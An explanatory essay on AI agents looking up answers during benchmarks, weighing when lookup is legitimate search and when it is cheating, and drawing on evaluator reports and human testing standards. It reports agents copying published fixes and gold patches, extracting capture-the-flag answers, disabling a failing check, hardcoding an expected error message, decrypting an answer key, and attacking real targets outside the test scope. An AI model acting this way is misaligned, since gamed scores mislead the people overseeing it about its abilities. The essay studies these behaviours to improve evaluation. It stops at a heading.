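# Looking up answers in tests of AI capability: when it is cheating and when it is legitimate search

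## How an AI agent comes to look up the answers to its own test

Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with an input and a criterion for success, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a system completes. The simplest benchmarks consist of questions and compare each reply with a stored answer. Others test agents. An agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act, typically including a command line, a file editor and a web search. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command, often for dozens of turns. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for people who build such tests, defines a grader as the logic that scores an attempt and a transcript as the complete record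 of the attempt, including every output, tool call and intermediate result.

Coding tasks suit automatic grading. The grader runs a set of tests on the code the agent submits, and the task counts as solved if the right tests pass. The grader doesn't check where the code came from, so an agent that worked out a repair gets the same mark as one that copied it from a web page. An evaluator has to read the transcripts to tell them apart. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by looking at the answer key.

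### Why agents have web access at all

Blocking internet access would stop most of the copying, but evaluators have reasons to keep the web available. For example, an agent that has to repair a program may first need to download several packages that the program needs to run. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, allowed internet access for this purpose in its runs of one coding benchmark. When its staff later searched the transcripts, they found that agents had also used the connection to read newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

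Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a similar problem at the AI company Poolside. They tried blocking GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, but the software that set up the agent and checked its work needed it too. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, requires a video from YouTube.

Adams and colleagues also argue for allowing search on principle, because a test without it would be less like the product they want to evaluate. People who use these agents at work mostly use them with a web connection. Some benchmarks are designed to test search itself. BrowseComp, for example, asks for facts that are hard to locate on the open web, so an offline version would make no sense.

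### Why the answers are within reach

Researchers publish many benchmarks with their answers so that others can run them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation company Scale AI, traced leaked answers to Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. A dataset's owner can restrict access to it there, but any user with access can upload an open copy. In one run, a search agent had worked out a wrong answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, when it found an unrestricted copy of the exam and submitted the answer stored there instead. Benchmark answers also appear in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports some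 leakage in every benchmark it covers.

Coding benchmarks have a deeper problem, because their answers were public before the tests existed. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later benchmarks followed. It began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported bug or request, and that changed the project's tests. It then required at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, and discarded anything that would not install or run. In each of the 2,294 remaining tasks, the model receives the report and the code as it stood before the change. The dataset also stores the original human-written fix for each task, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls the gold patch.

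This method produces realistic problems that a machine can grade, but it also means that somebody has already published a correct solution to each one. That hardly mattered for the runs themselves in 2023, because the models in the original experiments had no browser or command line. They received the report and some files as text and wrote a patch in reply. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

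The task itself can also contain the solution. Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, keeps a history of every change. If an evaluator copies a whole project and resets it to an earlier date, that history may still contain later changes, including the fix. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), this happened in SWE-bench and again in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of longer tasks.

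Security benchmarks take their answers from competitions. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into a deliberately vulnerable system or analyse a file to retrieve a secret string (the flag), which they submit as proof. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past contests, and competitors or organisers have posted walkthroughs of many of them. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had downloaded a walkthrough, searched the text for the letters that mark a flag, and submitted the match.

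Sometimes evaluators expose the answers by mistake. CAISI staff found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of collaborative software projects, gave its agents an access token that also opened the private repository with all the reference answers. In a few runs, the agents went straight to that repository.

An agent can learn to look up answers without being told to. Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If the reward is for passing a test, searching for a fix earns as much as devising one. CAISI says models may pick up the habit during this training, before they are evaluated. Adams and colleagues saw this in a model whose SWE-Bench Pro score rose 20% over one weekend of training, to about 64%, with no matching gain on other benchmarks. The model had been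 searching the git history for the change that fixed the bug it was asked to fix.

### Five things an agent might look up

Take an invented but typical task. A public Python library for handling dates crashes on time zones with a half-hour offset. A user reported the bug in 2021, and the maintainers repaired it some weeks later. An evaluator now gives an agent the code from before the repair, together with the user's report, and asks for a fix. Tests that the agent cannot see will decide whether the fix works. The agent has a command line and an open web connection, and it might look up:

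1. the library's documentation;
2. a forum thread on that type of error;
3. a similar fix in another project;
4. the later version of the library, which contains the actual fix;
5. the benchmark's own file of correct patches.

All five are lookups, meaning any use of outside information during a test. After lookup 1 or 2, the agent still has to find the faulty lines and write the repair. Lookup 3 reveals more of the answer, and how much depends on how similar the other project is. Adams and colleagues found a real example in a Terminal-Bench task about path tracing, a technique for rendering images. The agent searched for related problems and found smallpt, a published program that had inspired the task but did not contain its answer. They write that relating a new problem to a solved one is a key engineering skill, and that the case "cannot be dismissed as cheating outright".

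Lookup 4 gives the agent the solution. CAISI's transcripts show OpenAI's o3 fetching the current source code from GitHub and installing the newest release of a library to read it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-software company Cursor, found agents that retrieved the accepted pull request and reproduced it almost word for word. Sometimes the test environment reveals that a fix exists. One of Jain's cases concerned a 2019 bug in a tool called jq, but the evaluator's machine had a copy of jq that already included the fix. When the agent could not reproduce the bug, it concluded that someone had already fixed it and searched for the fix.

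The file in lookup 5 exists only because the test exists, so no working programmer could consult it. Jain's audit also identified a case of this lookup, in which an agent had found a mirror of SWE-bench with the hidden tests and the gold patch on the page.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the set-up. Hamin and Edelman, summarising CAISI's transcripts from 2025, reported successful lookups of newer code in at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which human reviewers had removed unclear tasks. Jain reported lookups through the public web in 57% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8.

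### Training contamination and grader gaming

Lookup happens during the test, whereas training contamination happens earlier, when the questions or answers are in the data a model learns from. A contaminated model can reproduce them without a web connection. Jimenez and colleagues raised this concern in 2023. They compared tasks from before and after the start of that year, found little difference in performance for most models, and pointed out that evaluators could keep adding tasks more recent than a model's training data. Newer tasks help against memorization but not against lookup, because a fix becomes public on the day the maintainers accept it, and an agent with web access can read it no matter when its training ended.

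Grader gaming is getting a high score from the automatic grader without doing the intended task. In an example from CAISI, OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead, and the tests passed. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from lookup by asking whether the agent's action changed what it knew about the answer or how the scorer treated an answer that was already fixed. A single run can involve both. One agent in Jain's audit obtained the hidden test files, then hardcoded the error message the tests required. The term "reward hacking" can refer to either, since Jain and the Poolside team use it for copying a known fix and other writers use it for grader gaming.

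### Where the disagreement lies

Evaluators mostly agree on these facts but draw the line between cheating and legitimate search in different places. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of security challenges, counts a search as cheating if the query names the challenge or the contest, even if no walkthrough comes back. By that standard, an agent working on the date library would be cheating if it typed the bug's reference number into a search engine, whatever it then read. The standard could easily cover lookup 2 as well as lookups 4 and 5. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* largely avoids the question because the agent's machine can connect only to the language model during the run. This also blocks online documentation, but blocking a source doesn't necessarily mean that using it would be cheating.

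CAISI draws the line between lookups 3 and 4. It uses the term solution contamination for cases where an agent accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, and argues that a programmer facing the bug for the first time could not have looked ahead to see how somebody else would solve it. Han and colleagues use a narrower term, search-time contamination, which covers only material that a web search finds and that derives from the test set itself. That includes a web copy of the patch file in lookup 5 but not the library's own later release, which the maintainers published for reasons unrelated to any test.

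Others do not draw a line in advance. Jain treats lookup 4 as a hack on SWE-bench, yet writes that "broad access may be part of the task" where a test concerns an agent's use of a real codebase and its surroundings. For Angulo and colleagues, prior access to an answer contaminates a score only when it lets the system reach that score without using the claimed capability. The technical term for that capability is the construct, which is what the evaluator wants to measure, as distinct from the score the test produces.

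The same questions can test different abilities. Humanity's Last Exam measures what a model knows and can reason out when the model has no access to outside information, and it also measures research skill when the model does. Han and colleagues ran it both ways, and the score of Sonar Deep Research, a search agent from Perplexity, roughly tripled with web access. Neither score is wrong, but the higher one needs a correction for the about 3% of questions on which the agent retrieved a copy of the exam.

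Whether lookup 4 ruins the date library result also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It does if the question is whether the agent can repair a bug that nobody has repaired yet. But if the evaluator wants to know how well the agent would serve a user stuck on an old release, the lookup is part of the job. Almost the first thing a competent engineer would do is check whether the maintainers have already fixed the bug, and an agent that wrote its own patch without checking would be doing the job worse. Lookup 5 is useless for either purpose.

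## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Psychologists test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly, so they have to ask what a test score shows. They call this problem construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It defines a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which the score provides evidence for claims about the ability the benchmark targets.

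One of their examples is GSM8K, a benchmark that targets multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A model that found the stored answers on the web would score 100%, but the score would not be evidence of multi-step reasoning.

In a study by Bean and colleagues, 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors who lack an agreed definition should at least say what the ability excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. The evaluator of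 the date library task could likewise write down, before any run, whether copying a published fix counts as repairing a bug.

### Four claims from one result

If the agent passes the date library task, one reader might conclude that it can repair bugs nobody has repaired yet. A test that supports this conclusion is a novel-problem test. An employer is more likely to want to know whether the agent could take over routine maintenance, using the documentation, search engine and package manager that the company's programmers use every day, and would need a working-performance test to find out.

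A company that sells a research assistant may care mainly about whether the agent can find information. The repair is then incidental, so a benchmark that tests finding obscure facts, such as BrowseComp, would be a better choice.

The remaining claim is about harm. Government evaluators want to know whether a competent criminal could use an agent to break into a company's network, for example. They care about the upper limit of what the agent can do, because a criminal can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The date library example fits this claim if the flaw lets an outsider take over any server that runs the library, and the agent's task is to exploit the flaw instead of fixing it.

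One pass rarely supports all four claims. If the agent copied the maintainers' fix, the evaluator learns that the agent can search and something about how it would handle maintenance work, but not whether it could have written the fix itself.

### The case for keeping solutions out of reach

The theoretical argument for withholding solutions comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which starts by observing that skill at a task is evidence of different things in people and in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can learn many other things. A chess program may play well only because its programmers understood chess.

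A system's skill depends on its intelligence, on the knowledge its developers build into it, which Chollet calls priors, and on its training data or practice, which he calls experience. With unlimited priors or data, developers can give a system any level of skill. The resulting score doesn't measure how well the system would handle a task its developers hadn't prepared it for.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure covers a stated range of tasks and accounts for a system's priors and experience, and for how much the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems with the same priors both reach 90% on a family of puzzles, one after a hundred examples and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much more intelligent by this definition. Neither would deserve much credit, though, if the test puzzles were nearly identical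 to the examples.

One of Chollet's historical cases is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Evans, who wrote it, could study such puzzles, work out the general solution himself and write it into the program. Chollet argues that when this happens the developers are solving the test, "rather than any AI".

These examples concern what developers put into a system before a test, but the same reasoning applies to what an agent looks up during one. Chollet distinguishes a system's ability to handle situations that are new to it from its ability to handle situations that are also new to its developers. The date library bug may be new to the agent, but the maintainers have already fixed it. If the agent copies their fix, it passes because they understood the bug, and as in the earlier examples, the score doesn't show how intelligent the system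 is.

However, the argument supports using new tasks more than it supports closing the network. Disconnecting the agent stops it from looking up solutions, but it may still have learned the fix in training. Chollet asks for tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and a bug that the maintainers fixed in public in 2021 fails that condition with or without a web connection. Conversely, if nobody has solved a problem, an agent with web access cannot find the solution online.

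Chollet also accepts that a plain skill score is sometimes the right measure. He writes that it is appropriate "if and only if" handling the task as specified is the end goal. An employer who wants bugs fixed, for example, has that goal.

### The case for leaving the web on

Professionals look things up, so a test of professional work that forbids it leaves out part of the work. In CAISI's transcripts of security tasks, agents consulted documentation and "cheat sheets" for programming languages. On cryptography challenges, they used FactorDB, a database of numbers and their factors, which can save an attacker a long calculation. CAISI staff considered these lookups legitimate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that a test that blocks legitimate strategies may fail to show what a model could do in a realistic setting. It adds that full internet access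 may be the most realistic way to measure the "ceiling" of a model's abilities on some tasks.

The upper limit of an agent's ability matters most when the score is meant to show how much harm the agent could cause. An employer that underrates an agent because the test banned searching loses some money, but a government that makes the same mistake about an agent that can attack computer networks may fail to prepare for the attacks.

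The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the conditions should reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and such an attacker has the internet. Agents also needed the connection to download tools. Because AISI wanted to estimate maximum capability, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behavior. The results therefore describe a more permissive set-up than the one the public gets.

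This policy caused a problem unrelated to measurement. In July 2026, AISI had several models attack simulated networks, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI still wants its cyber tests to be realistic, but its staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

Closed tests taken from human exams have another weakness, because their questions were written for people working under the restriction. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's results on AIME therefore wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Similar gaps between tests and real work could be common, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks.

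### How well each score carries over

An employer who reads a closed score has to guess how the agent will perform with internet access. The difference can be large, as it was for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. An agent with access has to write useful queries, judge which pages to trust and notice when it has enough information. A closed test measures none of these skills, so two agents with equal closed scores may perform very differently at work. The direct way to find out is to compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting, but only 31% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed did so.

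An open score on old tasks has the opposite problem. The model that Adams and colleagues caught searching git histories had a new skill, but that skill worked only when the history already contained a solution.

Looked-up answers can make a score misleading even for employers who have no objection to copying. Every task in SWE-bench has a published solution, but not every bug on an employer's own list does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent repairs 90% of bugs when it can find a published fix and 50% when it can't. It could score 90% on a benchmark made entirely of solved bugs. If one in ten of the employer's bugs has a published fix, the agent will repair 9% of the total by looking up the fix and another 45% without one, for an overall rate of 54%. The employer would consider every lookup in the benchmark run legitimate, but the score would still be far too high for its own bugs,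 because a much larger share of the benchmark's bugs have published fixes.

The evaluator could correct for this by choosing tasks in realistic proportions or by measuring the two situations separately. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component separately whenever an ability has several, and 61% of the benchmarks they reviewed tested such an ability. An agent that fixes bugs with web access uses at least two abilities, finding existing fixes and writing new ones.

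### What examiners of people have learned

People who set exams for humans face a similar decision when a candidate asks for an aid. In the United States they turn to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes them jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA).

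AERA's *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, a set of briefing slides on the 2014 edition of the *Standards*, distinguishes two kinds of change to a test. An accommodation keeps the intended construct and produces scores comparable with those from the ordinary test. A modification changes the construct, so the scores may not be comparable.

Whether an aid is legitimate depends on what the exam is meant to measure. NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025) describes a student with a severe visual impairment who takes a history exam with someone reading the questions aloud. The exam is meant to measure the student's knowledge of history, and the reader supplies none of it. In a test of whether a child can read print, the reader would be doing the child's task. NCME also describes a law graduate who uses a laptop for the bar exam because a brain injury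 affects their motor control. The laptop is legitimate because the exam assesses qualifications for practising law, not handwriting.

*Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) separates the skills a person needs to take a test from the skills the test targets. On the date library task, installing packages is a skill needed to take the test, and writing the repair is the target skill. An agent that downloads a package is therefore like the student with the reader. But if it downloads the later release and copies the fix, it has received help with the target skill.

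A badly chosen rule can be too strict or too permissive, and Tindal (2025), in *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*, gives the technical terms for the resulting errors. Evidence can underrepresent the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure, as it would if an evaluator of everyday programming banned documentation. It can also contain construct-irrelevant variance, which means score differences caused by something outside the construct, such as an agent's luck in finding a copy of the answers on a test of repair. Identical conditions don't prevent either error. Tindal quotes a passage from the *Standards* which says that changing the procedure for some people can make scores more comparable.

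The parallel with AI has limits. The *Standards* reserve accommodations for people with a specified need, and qualified staff decide who gets them. An AI evaluator normally gives every agent the same access, and there is no disability or language barrier to remove. In both cases, though, it matters whether the aid does part of the work that the test is meant to measure.

#### A medical exam with and without a reference

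The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialist physicians, ran an experiment on this question. Physicians had complained that its recertification exam was closed-book although they look things up when they treat patients. Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, randomly assigned 825 physicians to four groups. Two groups took the exam closed-book, one in the usual time and one with extra time. The other two had the same time limits but could use UpToDate, an electronic medical reference. All four groups answered the same questions. According to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), the exam had 120 questions, the extra time was 15 minutes, and physicians with access opened the reference for 45% of the questions.

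The open-book groups took 110 seconds per question, compared with 79 for those without the reference. Their questions also separated strong from weak candidates slightly better. Lipner and colleagues measured this using discrimination, a statistic that is higher when stronger candidates are much more likely than weaker ones to answer a question correctly. It averaged 0.39 with the reference and 0.34 without.

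Kuehn (2017) reported for the medical news service Medscape that the more skilled physicians seemed to gain more from UpToDate. This was surprising, since the less knowledgeable had more to look up. ABIM (2017) expected little effect on the pass rate. A statistical analysis of the answers indicated that the exam measured the same single factor in both formats, so it had not become a test of searching. In the terms of the *Standards*, UpToDate worked like an accommodation. ABIM (2017) announced that physicians could use it in recertification exams from 2018.

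The trial has weaknesses even as evidence about physicians. The exam didn't count towards certification, so participants may have tried less hard than usual. ABIM ran the study and employed three of its four authors, and UpToDate's owner stood to gain a customer. Better discrimination also doesn't prove that an exam is relevant to patients, as Steven Weinberger of the American College of Physicians argued in an editorial published with the study. He said the exam should find and close gaps in knowledge that matter to a physician's practice.

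Closed exams may still be useful for predicting work despite this result. Reed, West and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship of Electronic Medical Knowledge Resource Use and Practice Characteristics*, note that performance on ABIM's recertification exam, which was still closed-book then, is associated with quality of care. Physicians who know more medicine from memory probably also ask better questions when they use a reference.

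The trial does not show that web access has no effect on what an AI benchmark measures. UpToDate explains diseases and treatments rather than storing exam answers, so it is comparable to the date library's documentation. If it had contained the exam's questions, the physicians would have been like students who practise on live test items. Rodriguez and Thurlow list such practice among the most egregious kinds of test preparation because it can invalidate any conclusion from the score.

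The physicians also had a fixed amount of time, and looking something up used up some of it. Only 54% of those surveyed said they had enough time to look things up, and Lipner and colleagues limit their conclusion to exams with time constraints. An agent can read a page in a moment and may have hours for a task, so it has less reason than the physicians did to rely on what it already knows.

The single-factor finding is the hardest to apply to AI agents. The physicians all had similar training, so those who knew more could also make better use of a reference. AI agents from different developers don't share such training. One agent might know little but search very well, and if the test group included an agent like that, the open and closed formats could easily measure different things. Evaluators would have to run the experiment on agents to find out.

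### The realistic setting, and where it gives no verdict

To decide individual cases, CAISI considers a solution contaminated when the agent used information that the evaluator did not intend it to use and that would not be available in the realistic setting the evaluation imitates. The reason is external validity, which CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* describes as whether results will generalize beyond the study. If the agent relies on something it won't have in real use, its score will not generalize to that use.

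To apply the criterion, the evaluator has to decide which person the agent stands in for, and at what point in time. Suppose it stands in for the maintainer who first dealt with the date library bug in 2021. That person had the documentation, the forum and the code of other projects. The later release did not exist yet, so copying from it is contamination. The date matters for the other sources too, because the current documentation may describe the repaired behavior, and a forum thread from 2023 may discuss the same bug.

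The agent could instead stand in for a programmer in 2026 whose company still uses the old release. That programmer could find the published fix and would be sensible to copy it. The task, the files and the agent's actions are the same, but the verdict is the opposite. Both settings are realistic, and the criterion does not help choose between them, because applying it requires a setting to be chosen first.

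Benchmark authors don't always specify the setting either. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified gave no clear instruction about internet access, and CAISI had been running the benchmark with access when it learned from other evaluators' posted transcripts that they ran it without.

CAISI's rules for CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents exploit known software vulnerabilities, show a related difficulty. CAISI lets agents download the software's source code, because human vulnerability researchers often do the same, but forbids them to look up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made exploit code. A real attacker who knew of the vulnerability could search for those too, so realism alone doesn't explain the ban. The ban makes sense if CAISI wants to know whether the agent can develop an exploit, which is a narrower question than whether an attacker using the agent would break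 in.

In cases like these, it helps to ask whether the information will exist in the situations the evaluator wants to predict. It often will for a company with many outdated libraries, but it won't for a maintainer facing a new bug or a team at a live security competition, where nobody has published a walkthrough yet. A mathematician would search the literature before starting on a problem, but a proof found there would not be a new result. The evaluator still has to choose the situations, but that choice depends on how the score will be used, which the evaluator should know, rather than on the task's history.

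### Which lookups fit which claim

If the score is meant to show that a model can solve new problems, documentation and general forum threads are acceptable, because a programmer with an unsolved bug has them too. A similar fix from another project is usually acceptable for the same reason, but it makes the result less impressive. According to Chollet, a task that closely resembles earlier ones requires little generalization, so an evaluator who wants to measure learning ability should choose tasks that don't. The later release is not acceptable because it contains the solution, which a programmer with an unsolved bug wouldn't have.

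An evaluator measuring performance on the job can also allow use of the later release, if people doing that job could find it. The tasks should then include bugs with and without published fixes in roughly the proportions that occur in the job.

If the claim is about searching, the later release may be what the agent should find. The benchmark's patch file is a less obvious case. Such files exist only for tests, so an agent's skill at finding them will never help a user with a research question, even though an agent that finds one has searched well.

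To test the claim about harm, the evaluator should allow any source a real attacker could reach. For the version of the date library with the security flaw, those sources include published exploits and the later release, since comparing the old and new code could reveal the flaw and many servers may still be running the old code. The result then supports a claim about attacks on known flaws in outdated systems, but not a claim that the agent can discover flaws or write exploits unaided. An evaluator who wants to test those abilities has to exclude these sources. The result also leaves open how much the agent adds, because a criminal could have found a published exploit without it. Even when the aim is to find the upper limit of what the agent can do, the evaluator shouldn't allow the patch file or a stored flag. No real target comes with one, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model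 evaluations* warns that such shortcuts can make an evaluation overstate a model's capabilities.

The table applies these judgments to the five lookups, with their numbers from the date library example.

| What the score should show | Whom the agent stands in for | Documentation or forum thread (1, 2) | Similar fix in another project (3) | Later release with the fix (4) | Benchmark's patch file (5) |
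|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It solves new problems | Someone facing a problem that nobody has solved | Accept, if they don't contain the fix | Accept, but give less credit the closer the match | Reject | Reject |
| It does a job well with normal resources | A worker in that job, at a stated date | Accept | Accept | Accept if the worker could find it, and include tasks without a published fix | Reject |
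| It searches well | A researcher looking for existing information | Accept | Accept | Accept; it may be the correct find | Reject |
| It could do harm at its full ability | A capable attacker with an open connection | Accept | Accept | Accept for attacks on known flaws; reject for claims about finding new ones | Reject |

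## Deciding what counts as cheating

Once evaluators decide what a score should show, they can identify which lookups would make it useless for that purpose. Whether an agent that used one of those lookups cheated is a separate question. At least five definitions of cheating are in use, and the same run can count as cheating under one but not another.

### Five definitions

The simplest working definition is that an agent cheats if it looks up the answer, and some evaluators come close to using it. *Every Model Cheats* used the instruction "Do not search the internet for the flag or solution" in its tests, but it also counted reading flag files on the evaluator's own systems as cheating.

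Under AISI's July 2026 definition, an agent cheats if it goes beyond the task's scope or does something the rules expressly forbid. It must also do so to reach its goal through a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution that the task should not permit or that its designers did not mean to permit. Every task in AISI's cyber tests has a defined scope and a set of rules. The agent has to break into systems, but only those that belong to the exercise.

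Under the definition used by CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman write that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task works, solving it in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". NIST's *Background*, which opens CAISI's 2025 write-up on the subject, explains that the evaluator's intent is the one that matters for measurement. CAISI does not try to work out whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was breaking an unstated expectation.

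Han and colleagues define search-time contamination rather than cheating, but evaluators have to use their definition to judge runs that may involve cheating. Contamination occurs when an agent's search returns a page that contains clues to the answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". The definition depends only on where the page came from, not on the agent's instructions or the purpose of the test.

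The most recent definition relies on common sense. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CheatBench*, a cheating benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that an assignment creates expectations of honest work even when nobody states them. A candidate given a problem in an interview knows to work alone even if the interviewer doesn't list every forbidden action. An agent cheats if it breaches such expectations, but it may explore its files and use general references.

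### How CheatBench draws the line

Each CheatBench environment has an assignment that calls for honest work, a planted clue that leads to a shortcut, and an action that counts as cheating. One is a round of GeoGuessr, a game in which players use visual details to work out where a photograph was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file containing the reference coordinates. An agent may notice the metadata without cheating, but it cheats if it tries to read or use the file.

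The software category, 20 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, is the closest to the date library task. The agent can reach the git history and GitHub. Phan and colleagues add one sentence to each prompt: "This task is a work-test for a job interview." With this framing, an agent cheats if it uses a retrieved solution, tampers with the evaluation, or deliberately looks for an existing solution to the bug, even if it finds nothing. It may read documentation, research facts and inspect the project's history up to the starting version. Coming across the fix by accident is not cheating if the agent does not use it.

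The added sentence matters because Phan and colleagues accept that looking up a published solution can be a good way to handle an ordinary software request. An agent that copies the maintainers' fix to the date library is therefore cheating in a job interview, but not necessarily when it works for a user.

Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories. Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, but an agent's average is a poor predictor of whether it will look up a published fix in a software task. GPT-6 Sol averaged 72% across all categories but did not cheat on any software task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 75% but cheated on only 5% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also did not cheat on any software task, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on 68% of them.

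Some features of the design probably raise the rates. In several environments an agent cannot succeed honestly. The checker for a jigsaw task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts a planted number unrelated to the picture, and the grader for the writing task accepts only text nearly identical to another candidate's. Agents in these environments may fail many times at honest work before they take the shortcut, so they might cheat less on tasks they can solve. One category measures sycophancy, meaning how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion. Sycophancy is a fault, but few people would call it cheating on a test. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can also be too low, since an agent that ignores a planted shortcut may still take others.

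Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change an agent's behavior. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess experiment, in which the agent could secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt described a test of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When they changed the prompt to describe a test of its "chess ability with other players", the share of runs in which GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine fell from 90% to 15%. They ran each version only 20 times, but the drop is too large to put down to chance. An expectation that seems obvious to the person writing the prompt may be much less clear to the agent.

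### Eight cases

To compare the definitions, suppose that the date library evaluator wants to know whether the agent can repair a bug nobody has repaired yet. The prompt mentions the job interview but has no rule about the web. The agent might use any of the five lookups, and three further cases involve no lookup or a different kind of test:

- The agent saw the maintainers' fix in training and writes it out from memory.
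- The agent disables the check that fails, as OpenAI's o4-mini did in CAISI's example of grader gaming.
- On a search benchmark that asks for an obscure fact, an agent finds the fact on a museum's website.

| Case | Simple definition: looks up the answer | AISI: breaks a rule or leaves the scope | CAISI: defeats the evaluator's intent | Han and colleagues: retrieves material derived from the test | Phan and colleagues: breaches the assignment's norms |
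|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation (1) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Forum thread without the fix (2) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Similar fix in another project (3) | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Later release with the fix (4) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benchmark's patch file, found online (5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix remembered from training | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
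| Check disabled, no lookup | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search benchmark, answer on an ordinary page | Yes | No | No | No | No |

All five definitions permit the documentation and the forum thread and rule out the patch file. AISI's position on the patch file is inferred, because this prompt has no rule about it, but it is hard to imagine a repair task whose scope includes the test's own answers.

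The similar fix is a problem only for the simple definition, which does not specify how close a solution to another problem must be before it counts as the answer. Adams and colleagues' agent, working on the path-tracing task, found a program that had inspired the task but did not solve it, and whether that program counts as the answer is debatable.

The definitions differ most on the later release. Using it is cheating by CAISI's realistic-setting criterion, but Han and colleagues' definition does not cover it, since the release does not derive from the test. Under AISI's definition the answer depends on the scope, which this prompt doesn't set. AISI mentions searching online for existing solutions as a known example of cheating, so its staff might well count it. If the evaluator added a line forbidding later versions, using the release would clearly be cheating. A ban on all web use would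 likewise make it cheating to read the documentation, even though reading it doesn't spoil a test of repair.

A remembered fix fits neither of CAISI's two kinds of cheating, solution contamination and grader gaming. CAISI treats training contamination as distinct from solution contamination, and a model that writes down a remembered fix is not gaming the grader. CAISI's general definition of cheating nearly fits, because a remembered fix makes the score just as misleading as a copied one does, but it is unclear whether a model that simply writes what it has learned is exploiting anything.

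Disabling the check requires no outside information, so neither the simple definition nor Han and colleagues' definition covers it. It counts as cheating under the other three because the agent was asked for a repair and did not make one.

On the search benchmark, the agent did what the task required, and its behavior counts as cheating only under the simple definition. But a run on a search benchmark can also start with legitimate search and end in cheating. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model began a BrowseComp question with legitimate web searches, grew suspicious of the question's odd structure, identified the benchmark and wrote code to decrypt the answer key. In one of two such cases, it then confirmed the decrypted answer with an ordinary search, so a reviewer who read only the end of that transcript would see a model checking a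 fact on the web.

### Why lookup is neither necessary nor sufficient

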